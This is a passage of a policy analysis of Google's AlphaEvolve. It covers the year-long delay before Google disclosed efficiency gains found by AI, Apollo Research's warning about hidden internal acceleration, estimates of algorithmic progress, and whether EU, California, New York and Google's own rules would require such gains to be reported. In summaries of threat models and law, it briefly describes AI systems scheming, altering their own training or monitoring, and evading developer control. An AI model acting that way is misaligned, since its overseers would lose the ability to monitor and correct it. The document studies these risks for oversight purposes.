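Outsiders can't confirm the size of Google's gains, though. A circle-packing problem is the same for everyone, but the 23% kernel speedup compares a new rule with Google's old one, on Google's kernel and matrix shapes. An outsider could rent a TPU but couldn't repeat the test without the old rule, the kernel and the matrix shapes. Checking the 1% cut in Gemini's training time would also require a breakdown of where the time goes in a training run, and checking the 0.7% of computing capacity recovered would require Google's private records of jobs and machines.

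### What the announcement left out

Novikov and colleagues did not say when Google began using the tiling rule. Going by the announcement's phrase "over the past year", Google could have used it for anywhere from a few weeks to about a year before disclosing it.

One phrase suggests that Google had been using the tiling rule for at least a few months before the announcement. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve made it more efficient to train the language models "underlying AlphaEvolve itself". Taken literally, those are the Gemini 2.0 models. Google first released the last of them in February 2025, so the rule would have been in use before then. But in the white paper, they write of gains for "future versions" of these models, so they may have meant the Gemini family in general.

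Google also didn't say how much computing the searches used. A hypothetical search that tested 2,000 programs, at the 100 hours each that the white paper calls feasible, would use 200,000 hours of computing. Google could probably save at least that much computing time, since the tiling rule speeds up every training run that uses it, but outsiders can't calculate the net gain.

Google also did not say how many engineering problems it had tried. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known answer on about 5% of problems. In engineering, the public knows of four successes and no failures, which is unlikely to be the full record. Unreported failures wouldn't make the four gains smaller, but they would be a reason to expect less from the next attempt.

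Neither the announcement nor the white paper describes a risk review of AlphaEvolve's use inside Google. The safeguards Google did describe were meant to catch incorrect or inefficient code. The white paper's acknowledgments thank senior staff, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, for "reviewing this work" on the tiling rule and the circuit, but give no details of what the reviews covered. Google may have assessed the risks without mentioning it. Technical tests may also have been enough for a rule that only chooses tile sizes. But the rule shortened the training of Gemini, and Google did not say whether anyone had considered the effects of using an AI system to speed up the development of its successors.

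## 2025: what the delay was taken to show

As far as is known, Google has not publicly explained why it waited more than a year to announce its scheduling rule. The delay could mean that a developer can speed up its own AI work without anyone outside noticing. It could also be the time a large company normally needs to test, write up and approve a result. Or the gains may have been so small that the timing hardly matters. More than one of these can be true, because a delay with an ordinary cause leaves the public just as uninformed as a deliberate one.

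### Feedback loops behind closed doors

In April 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report arguing that AI that developers use only inside their own companies is a cause for worry. By then, Google had been using the scheduling rule for more than ten months.

Apollo argues that AI researchers are among a developer's scarcest and most expensive workers, so a system that can do part of their job may be worth more to the company if used internally than if sold. Selling it would also give rivals access to it. Apollo therefore expects developers to keep some of their most capable systems to themselves, possibly for as long as those systems are in use. Each system would help build a better one, which would then replace it.

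A rough calculation illustrates how fast this could go. Apollo assumes that algorithms improve threefold each year, which means that a year from now a developer could train an equally good model with a third of the computing. It then supposes that an internal AI system raises the yearly improvement to ninefold. The time *t*, in years, that the developer now needs for what used to be a year's progress is given by

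9^t = 3, so t = 0.5

A year of progress would take six months. Apollo expects progress to speed up further, because each new system would replace the previous one in the research team.

People outside the company might not see any of this. They can test a model once it is on sale, and they can often spot a large new data center, but a company can improve its software without launching a product or constructing a building. Apollo warns that a runaway acceleration inside a company "may not produce any externally visible warning shots".

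Apollo looked for public evidence of long internal use and found only a few cases. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished a speech system called Voice Engine more than a year before making it public. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. These companies were mostly holding back products. Google's scheduling rule, which was never going to be a product, is closer to Apollo's concern because Google was using AI to get more out of its own computers.

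The case still only partly matches *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which covers highly advanced systems with broad abilities. Apollo considers specialized systems less likely to cause severe harm. The early version of AlphaEvolve proposed a short formula, while people chose the problem, supplied the simulator and decided to install the result. In Apollo's worst cases, an AI system can change its own training or the software that monitors it, and nothing in the public record suggests that AlphaEvolve could do either.

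The gains were also far smaller than in Apollo's example. To go from threefold to ninefold improvement a year through savings like the 1% cut in Gemini's training time, Google would need roughly 109 such savings a year, or one every 3.3 days, since (1/0.99)^109 is about 3.

There is also reason to doubt that software alone could drive a hidden acceleration. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some of the most important advances help more as training runs get bigger. In one comparison, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network in a small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run with 30 times as much computing. If most progress works like this, a developer that wants to move much faster also needs much larger training runs, and the chips and electricity for those are hard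 to hide. Epoch AI considers the evidence suggestive but shaky, and thinks automated researchers might find a way around the problem.

Apollo recommended that developers test a system for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own) before using it internally, and set rules on which people and AI systems may use it. It also recommended that they create an oversight board with a technical team, share key information with selected staff and government agencies, and prepare emergency plans with governments.

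These measures might not have revealed the scheduling rule any sooner. Apollo proposed giving the public little more than an outline of a company's safeguards, partly because it feared that details would intensify the race between developers. Officials would learn more, including what a system can do, who may use it and how the company tested it, but not necessarily how much computing the system had saved. To see whether a feedback loop was speeding up, they would need regular figures on such gains, which Apollo did not ask for.

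### Ordinary reasons for a long delay

The scheduling rule's delay of 12 to 17 months was not unusual for Google. The company announced its use of AlphaChip about ten months after the first chip went to the factory, and it used Ling and colleagues' change to Borg for about a year before publishing it. The likely causes of the delay are trade secrecy, the time needed to measure the gain, and a wish to announce several results together. These can explain it without a special effort to hide AI progress, but all three are inferences from Google's general behavior.

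The best evidence for secrecy comes from press reports on Google DeepMind's publication rules. On 1 April 2025, six weeks before the AlphaEvolve announcement, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, mentions a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) identifies the newspaper's sources as seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's lead.

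*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the embargo applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, and that the rules particularly affected work that could reveal commercially valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

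AlphaEvolve fits that description well, since it relies on generative AI and saves Google money. But a six-month embargo would explain at most half of the delay. A full embargo is also hard to reconcile with the dates, because the paper would have had to be ready by mid-November 2024, before Google had released any of the Gemini 2.0 models that the white paper describes. The researchers could have had those models early, or the embargo could have covered an earlier draft. None of these accounts mentions AlphaEvolve or gives a start date for the stricter rules. They establish that Google DeepMind had a motive and a procedure for holding back such work, but not that either applied to AlphaEvolve.

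If Google was protecting something, it was probably the method. The scheduling rule suits Google's own mix of jobs, so a rival would gain little by copying it. The method was easier to imitate, and Asankhaya Sharma had an open-source version working within three weeks of the announcement. If Google expected copies, it had a good reason to use the method privately for a while. But it had already published the basic idea in the FunSearch paper of December 2023, so by 2024 it had less to protect than with an entirely new technique.

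Measurement would also have taken time. Google reported that the rule "continuously" recovers capacity, which a few days of data could not have shown. But a few months of records should have been enough for a first figure, so measurement alone is unlikely to explain a delay of more than a year.

The form of the announcement supports the idea that Google was waiting to present several results at once. Google DeepMind (2025) described the data-center, chip and training work together, as the product of one general system whose benefits multiply across the company's computers. The seven-line formula would have made a modest paper on its own, but together with a faster Gemini kernel and a new way to multiply matrices, it became evidence that a single system could improve many kinds of code. Presenting results together means that the oldest has to wait for the newest. But Google could have added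 a sentence about the formula when it updated its FunSearch post in December 2024, without describing the new system.

Secrecy also has disadvantages for Google, which give it some reason to publish eventually. Nolan cites data from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks researchers' careers, showing that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the stricter publication rules may have made the laboratory less attractive. The current and former employees Nolan interviewed also blamed rivals' pay and shares, low morale, and frustration over Google's position in the AI race, so the effect of the rules is uncertain.

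These explanations make Google's behavior look less sinister, but they do little to address Apollo's concern. Routine review would also delay news of a much larger gain. An embargo on strategically sensitive work would probably delay it longer, because a larger gain is more valuable to competitors. A developer could therefore keep an important acceleration quiet for a year without anyone at the company deciding to deceive the public.

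### How many days of progress the gains were worth

Many readers concluded that the gains were minor. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, noted that Google had been using AlphaEvolve for a year and called the numbers "ok", but not good enough to matter in a high-level analysis. It also credited the 1% training saving to the new matrix-multiplication method, although the saving came from the tiling rule.

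Converting a saving into time makes this judgment easier to test. Suppose the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* days, a developer needs only g^(−t/365) of the original amount. If a better kernel cuts the requirement by a fraction *s*, it does the work of *t* days of ordinary progress, where

g^(−t/365) = 1 − s

t = 365 × ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

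For a 1% saving and threefold yearly progress, this is 365 × 0.01005 / 1.0986, or about 3.3 days.

The answer depends on *g*, and researchers disagree about its value. The newest estimate is in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a study from GovAI, an AI policy research center. It pools four earlier estimates into a rate of 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold a year. The most heavily used of the four concerns the cost of running a model rather than training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the prices of using open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold, from a 2024 study.

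Other estimates are much further apart, partly because they measure different things. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay the same. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, which includes gains from better data and from the extra training that models receive after their main run. The highest figure is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly the compute needed to train a model falls once an earlier model has reached the same ability.

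| Estimate of progress | Yearly improvement | What a 1% saving is worth |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6-fold | 7.8 days |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold (range 1.5 to 7.5) | 4.0 days (1.8 to 8.7) |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 3.3 days |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2-fold to 6-fold | 2.0 to 5.3 days |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | 1.6 days (0.9 to 5.3) |
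| MIRI | 60-fold | 0.9 days |

The faster the field is moving, the less time a fixed saving is worth, but on all of these estimates the saving in Gemini's training was worth between one and nine days. This part of the argument holds up well even though the estimates are poor. Epoch AI explains that developers often don't publish how much computing they used, and that tests of ability quickly become too easy to show a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for models that matched older ones with less computing. It found yearly reductions of anywhere from 2-fold to 400-fold, and called the method "quite unreliable".

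The scheduling rule needs a different comparison, because it gives Google more usable computing without changing how models are trained. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used to train the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, an extra 0.7% equals 1.6 days of growth. Even that figure assumes Google put all the recovered capacity into training AI, which is unlikely, since the rule schedules every kind of job.

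The conversion also hides a difference between two kinds of saving. Most estimates of *g* count arithmetic operations, and a better algorithm reaches the same result with fewer of them. With the tiling rule, the same number of operations takes less time. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes most of the reduction in training time to using fewer operations, and other software improvements look relatively minor. A faster kernel saves Google time and money, but this kind of saving seems to have contributed less to AI progress so far.

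### A one-time saving and a faster rate of progress

On Tadepalli's central estimate, a single 1% saving puts Google about four days ahead of where it would have been, and that lead is the same a year later. With a new 1% saving every three months, Google would gain about 16 days in the first year and another 16 in the second. A year's progress would then take about 350 days, a modest speedup. The tiling rule couldn't produce repeated savings of this size by itself, because the kernel it speeds up takes only about 5% of Gemini's training time.

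Progress keeps accelerating only if each round of improvement makes the next one come sooner. Tadepalli models when this would happen if a developer's chips and human researchers stayed fixed in number. In the model, AI has to take over the remaining research tasks quickly enough, or the tasks that still need people will slow overall progress. AI also has to need less compute to run, and the drop has to be fast enough, or the same chips will have to cover more tasks without running any more automated workers.

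Tadepalli tests the second requirement by dividing the growth of AI's efficiency by the growth of research effort:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The result has to be above 1 for progress to sustain itself. At the estimated 1.07, each doubling of past research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just over the required 2. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data can't settle whether the result is above 1. Both requirements held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, a figure the paper warns against treating as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The explosion happened in none of the simulations where efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, and in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth.

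The best reply to the view that the gains were too small to matter is that they were data on efficiency progress. Efficiency progress accounts for 45% of Tadepalli's uncertainty about an explosion, more than all the other inputs together, and the paper calls better data on it the most valuable step. Developers have some of that data, and the year's delay kept a very small piece of it from everyone else. One saving adds about 0.01 to a yearly rate that could be anywhere between 0.42 and 2.02. Only a series of figures over several years could show whether the gains were getting larger or coming faster.

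Comments by AlphaEvolve's developers suggest that its self-improvement loop was slow. Matej Balog and Alexander Novikov discussed recursive self-improvement in *Google AlphaEvolve* (2025), an interview released on the day of the announcement. They said the gains were moderate and each turn of the loop took months, which matches the white paper. They added that they had not yet tried to train a new model on AlphaEvolve's output, which would have been a more direct way to pass its discoveries on to Gemini.

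Some of that waiting is hard to remove. Kohli told Sequoia Capital that one of the main obstacles to AI-driven discovery is validation, or confirming in the real world what a program has found on a computer. Kohli gave the example of drug development, where AI can now predict a protein's structure in a second but clinical trials take as long as before. Google's own loop has similar delays. A simpler circuit saves nothing until a factory makes the chip, and a better tiling rule does not help produce a new model until someone trains one. A faster search for improvements would not shorten either wait.

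The length of the delay also supports opposite conclusions about future progress. An older language model had found the scheduling rule, so the best models of 2025 were well able to make this modest kind of self-improvement, and newer ones might do considerably more. But if the gains had been accumulating for a year, they were already part of measured progress, and a forecaster who extended the recent trend and then added a boost because of the announcement would be counting them twice.

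The argument that the effect is already in the trend works best for the scheduling rule, the only result with a documented year of use. It also depends on which trend is used, since a chart of the best test scores by date would include any help from a faster kernel, but a chart of the arithmetic needed to reach a given score would not. The argument also assumes that the gains continue at their old pace. If Google finds more of them each year, a forecast from past data will be too low.

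### What one announced case can show

People who study these gains from outside can count only the ones a developer eventually announced, so the delays they calculate will tend to be too short. Suppose a company makes ten improvements with its own AI, announces four of them after about a year each, and keeps quiet about the other six. The average known delay would be a year, even though most of the improvements have no disclosure date at all. As a real example of undisclosed use, the AlphaChip team has said that Alphabet used the system in hardware it could not yet disclose.

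It is harder to tell whether the hidden gains are larger or smaller than the announced ones. They would be smaller if Google announced its most impressive results for publicity, and larger if it withheld its most valuable results to prevent imitation. Google has both motives, so the 1% saving in Gemini's training is a poor guide to the size of anything it has left out.

A made-up calculation shows how little one announcement can settle. Imagine a reader who thinks it equally likely that Google was hiding several larger gains in May 2025 and that it was hiding none. Suppose the chance of an announcement like AlphaEvolve's was 50% if there were larger hidden gains, perhaps because secrecy would have been stricter, and 60% if there were none. After seeing the announcement, the reader should put the chance of larger hidden gains at

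0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 45%

That is barely different from the 50% the reader started with, because an announcement like this one was to be expected either way.

This single case is much stronger evidence against the belief that outsiders would notice. The scheduling rule ran for more than a year with no sign that anyone outside Google knew about it, which is enough to show that an internal improvement can go unnoticed, at least when the gain is under 1%.

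A much larger gain would be harder to hide, because it should eventually produce better or cheaper models that outsiders can test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many tests of ability into one scale and proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations. But the method works only on models that outsiders can use, and Apollo is mainly concerned with models that never leave the company. Moderate accelerations could also be hard to recognize, because Epoch AI's 80% interval for the current rate of progress, twofold to fiftyfold a year, includes both the threefold rate in Apollo's example and the ninefold rate that would follow it. Measuring progress the same way every year would make such a change easier to detect, though probably only after it had been under way for some time.

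## 2025 and 2026: whether new rules would require such use to be reported

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models such as Gemini began to apply on 2 August 2025, less than three months after Google announced the scheduling rule. California's law on advanced AI followed on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws applied during the year Google used the rule without disclosing it, but they would matter if a developer did the same again.

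Suppose a large developer uses its best model to find a better scheduling rule and a faster training kernel. It installs both and tells nobody for a year. Both work without harming anyone, and each saves about 1% of the computing involved.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Lawyers have not settled whether the Act covers an AI system that never leaves the company. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of a longer legal memorandum, calls this "an open question". Apollo finds four passages in Article 2(1) that could bring such a system under the Act:

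| Words in the Act | How the test case could fall under them |
|---|---|
| "putting into service AI systems" | The developer runs the system in the EU for its own use |
| "placing on the market … AI systems" | The developer uses the system in its own business on the EU market |
| "deployers of AI systems" located in the EU | Engineers in an EU office use the system |
| "output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" | The scheduling rule runs in an EU data center |

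The last passage best fits gains a developer makes by using AI on its own systems, because it depends on where the output is used. Apollo's example is a foreign developer that gives a system's output to staff in the EU. Using an AI-written scheduling rule in a European data center looks similar, even if the AI ran only in California and is no longer in use. The training kernel might not be covered if the developer trains its models outside the EU.

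The developer would have three replies. The first is that Article 2(6) exempts systems built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Apollo considers this exception narrow. The Act contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products. Apollo also uses EU chemicals law as a guide, which limits "scientific research and development" to controlled work on a laboratory scale. A model built to study how neural networks work could qualify, but a system that speeds up the training of a commercial model probably couldn't. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology take the same view in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, published in January 2026.

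Second, Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its developer sells it or puts it into service. The developer could argue that a faster kernel is part of developing its next model. On Apollo's reading, the exemption ends when a system goes into use, even inside the company, so it wouldn't cover the system that wrote the kernel.

The third reply is probably the best. Recital 97, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, treats a general-purpose model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Apollo relies on this to cover internal models, as do Kwon and Casper. But under the same recital, the duties for models "should not apply" to a developer's own model used in "purely internal processes", if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't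 affect people's rights. A regulator could answer that scheduling and training are essential to everything the developer sells, but the developer could point out that it sold the same services before it had either improvement.

This dispute matters only if the developer keeps the model to itself. If it already sells the model in the EU, the Act covers the model anyway, and the only open question is whether the developer would have to report the savings.

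The more detailed duties are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document of July 2025 that developers can sign to show how they comply. Kwon and Casper describe what regulators receive from signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most far-reaching dangers:

- A framework for managing risk, which the Code describes as "high-level".
- A detailed Model Report on each model that the developer places on the market.
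- Reports of serious incidents, such as a major security breach, at any stage of a model's life.

A developer must update a Model Report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example through "access to additional tools". Connecting a model to an evaluator and a store of programs, as AlphaEvolve does, might count, but the developer decides whether the change is large enough to undermine its earlier case that the model is safe. Even an updated report would cover only the model's abilities and risks, so the developer could report that its model writes good kernels without disclosing that one of them is being used to train the model's successor.

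### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, explicitly covers internal use. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act's text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The duties on internal use apply to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

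This definition leaves out some systems that companies use to improve their own technology. AlphaChip is not a general-purpose model, so it wouldn't count however much it improved a chip. A smaller language model wouldn't count either. Google hasn't named the model that found its scheduling rule, so outsiders can't check whether it would have met the threshold.

In the test case, the developer's best model does meet it, so the developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". The developer must also explain how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, it must give California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting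 from ...".

During its silent year, the developer would therefore send about four summaries. Neither saving would have to appear in them, because of what the law counts as a catastrophic risk. The developer's model must be able to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of three things:

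- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A packing formula that engineers have read and tested does none of these. A careful developer might discuss AI research as a setting where a model could evade control, but it could leave out the results of that research.

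The public would learn even less. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the yearly report that the office must publish from 2027 covers safety incidents, not summaries. Developers must publish a separate report when they "deploy" a new model, but SB 53 defines that as making the model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company needs no such report.

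An employee could still disclose such use, but Kwon and Casper note that SB 53's whistleblower protections are for staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protections would probably not cover an engineer who noticed the saving while running a data center.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of the act follows California's text, including the thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk and the quarterly summaries. The test case would therefore begin as it would in California, with confidential summaries that need not mention the savings.

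New York's regulators will have more power to change this, however. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, and developers need that office's agreement to use a different reporting schedule. From 2028, the office's yearly public report will cover safety incidents and "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety", apart from trade secrets and certain other sensitive material.

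The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that promote safety and transparency. It could try to use this power to request figures on how much computing AI has saved, without a new law. A developer might object that a faster kernel has nothing to do with safety, and the office would have to explain the connection.

Large developers will have to register with the office and renew the registration every two years. The form covers their names, addresses, owners and contacts. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators will learn from this which companies to watch, but not which systems those companies run internally.

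New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to file a required document and failing to follow the company's own published framework. The law doesn't require developers to promise in their frameworks that they will report gains from using their AI on their own work, but New York could enforce such a promise if a developer made one.

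### The gaps that Kwon and Casper found

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in these laws. The first is unclear scope. Neither state defines "extensively", so a developer can't be sure when experiments with a model become internal use that requires a review. AlphaEvolve would be hard to classify because a few weeks of searching may involve little use of the model, while the resulting code runs on every machine for years.

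The second weakness is that the laws rely on assessments at fixed times, although an internal system can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains, connects to new tools and builds into more of its work throughout February. The company could judge each change too small to report. The test case raises a different problem. A system like AlphaEvolve can change the rest of the company's software while its own language model stays the same, so even a daily assessment of the model could miss both savings.

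The third weakness is that regulators depend on what companies tell them. California and New York will receive summaries without the underlying data, and neither state's law gives regulators an independent way to check the summaries. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. But officials would need to know what to request. In the test case, the evidence is in the scheduler and the training software, which they would have no reason to examine without a tip.

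### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

Google also has rules of its own. It published the current version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that this was still the newest version on 23 September. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions. Two of them concern machine-learning research and development:

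| Level | A model reaches it if it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration level 1 | Has helped to speed up AI development, with AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Level 3 |
| Automation level 1 | Can do everything that "any team of researchers at Google" does to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost | Level 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from the research organization RAND and indicate how well a developer should protect a model's weights from theft. Google recommends only level 3 for acceleration because it expects the speedup to come from models combined with other tools and working methods, so a thief with only the weights would gain less. AlphaEvolve fits this description well because its evaluator and program store matter as much as its model.

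Google's treatment of internal use has become stricter. In a September 2025 post on version 3.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said it would extend its safety reviews to "large-scale internal deployments" of models that reached advanced research levels. Version 3.1 refers instead to "high-risk" internal deployments, such as automating machine-learning research. If a model has reached one of the research levels, Google must decide that the remaining risk is acceptable before using it in this way. It must base this decision partly on a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced the risk enough. Further development of the model doesn't need this approval.

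A small team's search for a training kernel could count as high-risk under the new wording, because the test is now based on what the model does rather than how widely the company uses it. But the developer in the test case would need this review only if its model had already reached one of the levels. A lower level, for models that could evade basic oversight, also leads to a review of high-risk internal use.

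These reviews all take place inside the company. Google "aims" to inform governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Neither saving in the test case comes close to that threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, considers the new version an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment with "limited external accountability". The framework's governance section is one paragraph and doesn't name the people or committees who decide.

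### How far a 1% saving is from Google's threshold

Google doesn't say how much faster AI progress must become before it is "substantially accelerating", so there is no official number to compare with a 1% saving. The conversion from savings to days of progress still gives a rough idea. If the computing needed for a given ability normally falls by a factor of *g* each year, the number of separate 1% savings needed to make progress faster by a fraction *x* is

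n = x × ln(g) / ln(1/0.99)

One cell of the table shows Apollo's example, in which progress starts at threefold a year and doubles in speed (*x* = 1). Other cells show smaller speedups and other starting rates.

| If "substantially" meant | 2.5-fold yearly progress | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 9 savings a year | 11 | 23 |
| 50% faster | 46 | 55 | 115 |
| Twice as fast | 91 | 109 | 229 |

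A single saving falls far short of the figure in every row, but nine or eleven such savings a year is not implausible for a company with thousands of engineers and a tool that searches for improvements automatically. Google can interpret for itself the word that determines whether they would count.

The comparison with "historical rates" makes the threshold harder to apply, since Google doesn't say which years it means. If each year's gains become part of the record for the next comparison, a gradual acceleration might never look substantial. Google also couldn't confirm that a model had reached this level until after the acceleration had happened. To get some warning, the company sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels.

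Google also expects to use information about its "own progress at accelerating ML R&D" to judge whether a model is near these levels. This gives it a reason to collect figures that would show gains from using its AI on its own work, but the framework doesn't commit it to publishing them.

The public gets Google's own assessments of individual models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine-learning research among the framework's four main risk areas. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which does not rule out many small savings.

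### Proposals for fuller reporting

People who study AI research disagree about how much these savings matter. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on automating AI research, describes some observers who expect full automation and rapid acceleration, and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Regular figures from developers would help show who is right.

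Kwon and Casper set out several ways to improve reporting without endorsing one, and not all of them would reveal the savings in the test case:

| Option | Effect on the test case |
|---|---|
| Duties begin when a company relies on an AI system for important work | Could miss both savings, because the company relies on finished code and may have switched the AI off |
| Duties begin when a model's use passes a set amount of computing | Could miss both, because a search like AlphaEvolve's needs only thousands of model samples |
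| Duties begin when a company uses AI for listed tasks | Would catch the kernel if the list included AI research, and the scheduler if it included data centers |
| The company keeps records that regulators can inspect | Could reveal both, if the records cover changes to the company's own software |
| Three-monthly reports include data and methods as well as summaries | Could reveal both, if the report has to cover efficiency gains |

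A list of tasks looks like the best trigger for reporting, since a developer knows from the first day whether it is using a model to speed up training. To show how large the effect is, a report would also need a figure that Kwon and Casper don't propose, such as the share of training compute saved by changes that AI found. A company could add that figure to the summaries it already sends to California.

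The most serious objection is that reporting could expose trade secrets. Developers spend heavily on training methods, and information sent to a government can leak. Kwon and Casper accept this concern, but reply that banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already give regulators sensitive information under confidentiality rules. A percentage also reveals much less than a method, and Google published the 1% saving in Gemini's training without releasing the tiling rule. Even a figure alone can help a rival a little by showing that an improvement is possible, as Herrmann and Pallez conceded about their own packing rule. That is a reason to send such figures to a regulator in confidence, but not a strong reason to withhold them.

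Reporting also takes work, and Kwon and Casper expect the burden to grow with the amount of oversight. Regulators would need staff who can understand the reports. For large savings, though, most of the work is already done. Google had measured the kernel's speedup, the effect on training time and the recovered capacity before announcing them. Measuring hundreds of minor improvements would be a heavier burden, so a rule would need to set a minimum size for the improvements companies must report.

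A minimum size makes the figures easier to game. If companies had to report only savings of 2% or more, a developer could make eleven separate savings of 1% and report none of them, although together they would cut its computing by about 10.5%:

1 − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.105

Regulators could prevent this by asking for the yearly total as well. They would find it harder to stop a company from choosing whether to credit the model or its engineers. In one of Google's code migrations, the model generated 74% of the changes, but people reworked more than half of those. A developer could report the higher figure to look advanced, or credit its engineers to avoid attention. Using the same definition every year would make the trend informative even if the level was debatable. Inspectors could compare a sample of the claims with the company's records.

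Kwon and Casper add that reporting rules need credible penalties, and that authorities can impose them only if they find out about violations. They consider whistleblower protection essential because employees may be the only people who know about a violation. To work in the test case, that protection would have to cover the engineers who run schedulers and training software as well as safety staff.

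Confidential reports would still leave the public uninformed. A regulator could publish a combined figure for all developers. This would show whether the gains were growing and give companies some protection. But so few companies are above the thresholds that each might be able to estimate its rivals' figures by subtracting its own from the total.

The table gives the outcome of the test case under the rules as they stood at the end of November 2026, assuming that regulators add no new requirements.

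| Rule | Status | What triggers a duty | Who is told, and when | Must the developer report the savings? | Would the public learn of them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model duties apply since 2 August 2025 | Placing a model on the EU market; possibly also internal use | EU regulators, when the model goes on the market and after material changes | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, about every three months | No, unless they form part of such a risk | No |
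| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services, about every three months | No, unless they form part of such a risk | Only if the office chose to publish them and trade-secret limits allowed it |
| Google's framework, if the developer is Google | Version 3.1, voluntary | A model reaches a set level | Google's own reviewers, before high-risk internal use; governments only if a serious risk remains | No | Only if Google chose to publish them |

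## December 2025 to November 2026: Google's later reports on AI that improves AI

Once AlphaEvolve was public, Google sold access to it and reported new internal uses. In October and November 2026, Google also made two seemingly conflicting statements about whether AI was speeding up its research.

### AlphaEvolve as a Google Cloud product

Google Cloud opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers on 9 December 2025. In *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) invited organizations with a measurable optimization problem to apply for early access. To show that the tool worked, they repeated Google's 2025 results for data centers, Gemini training and TPU design, but reported no new internal results.

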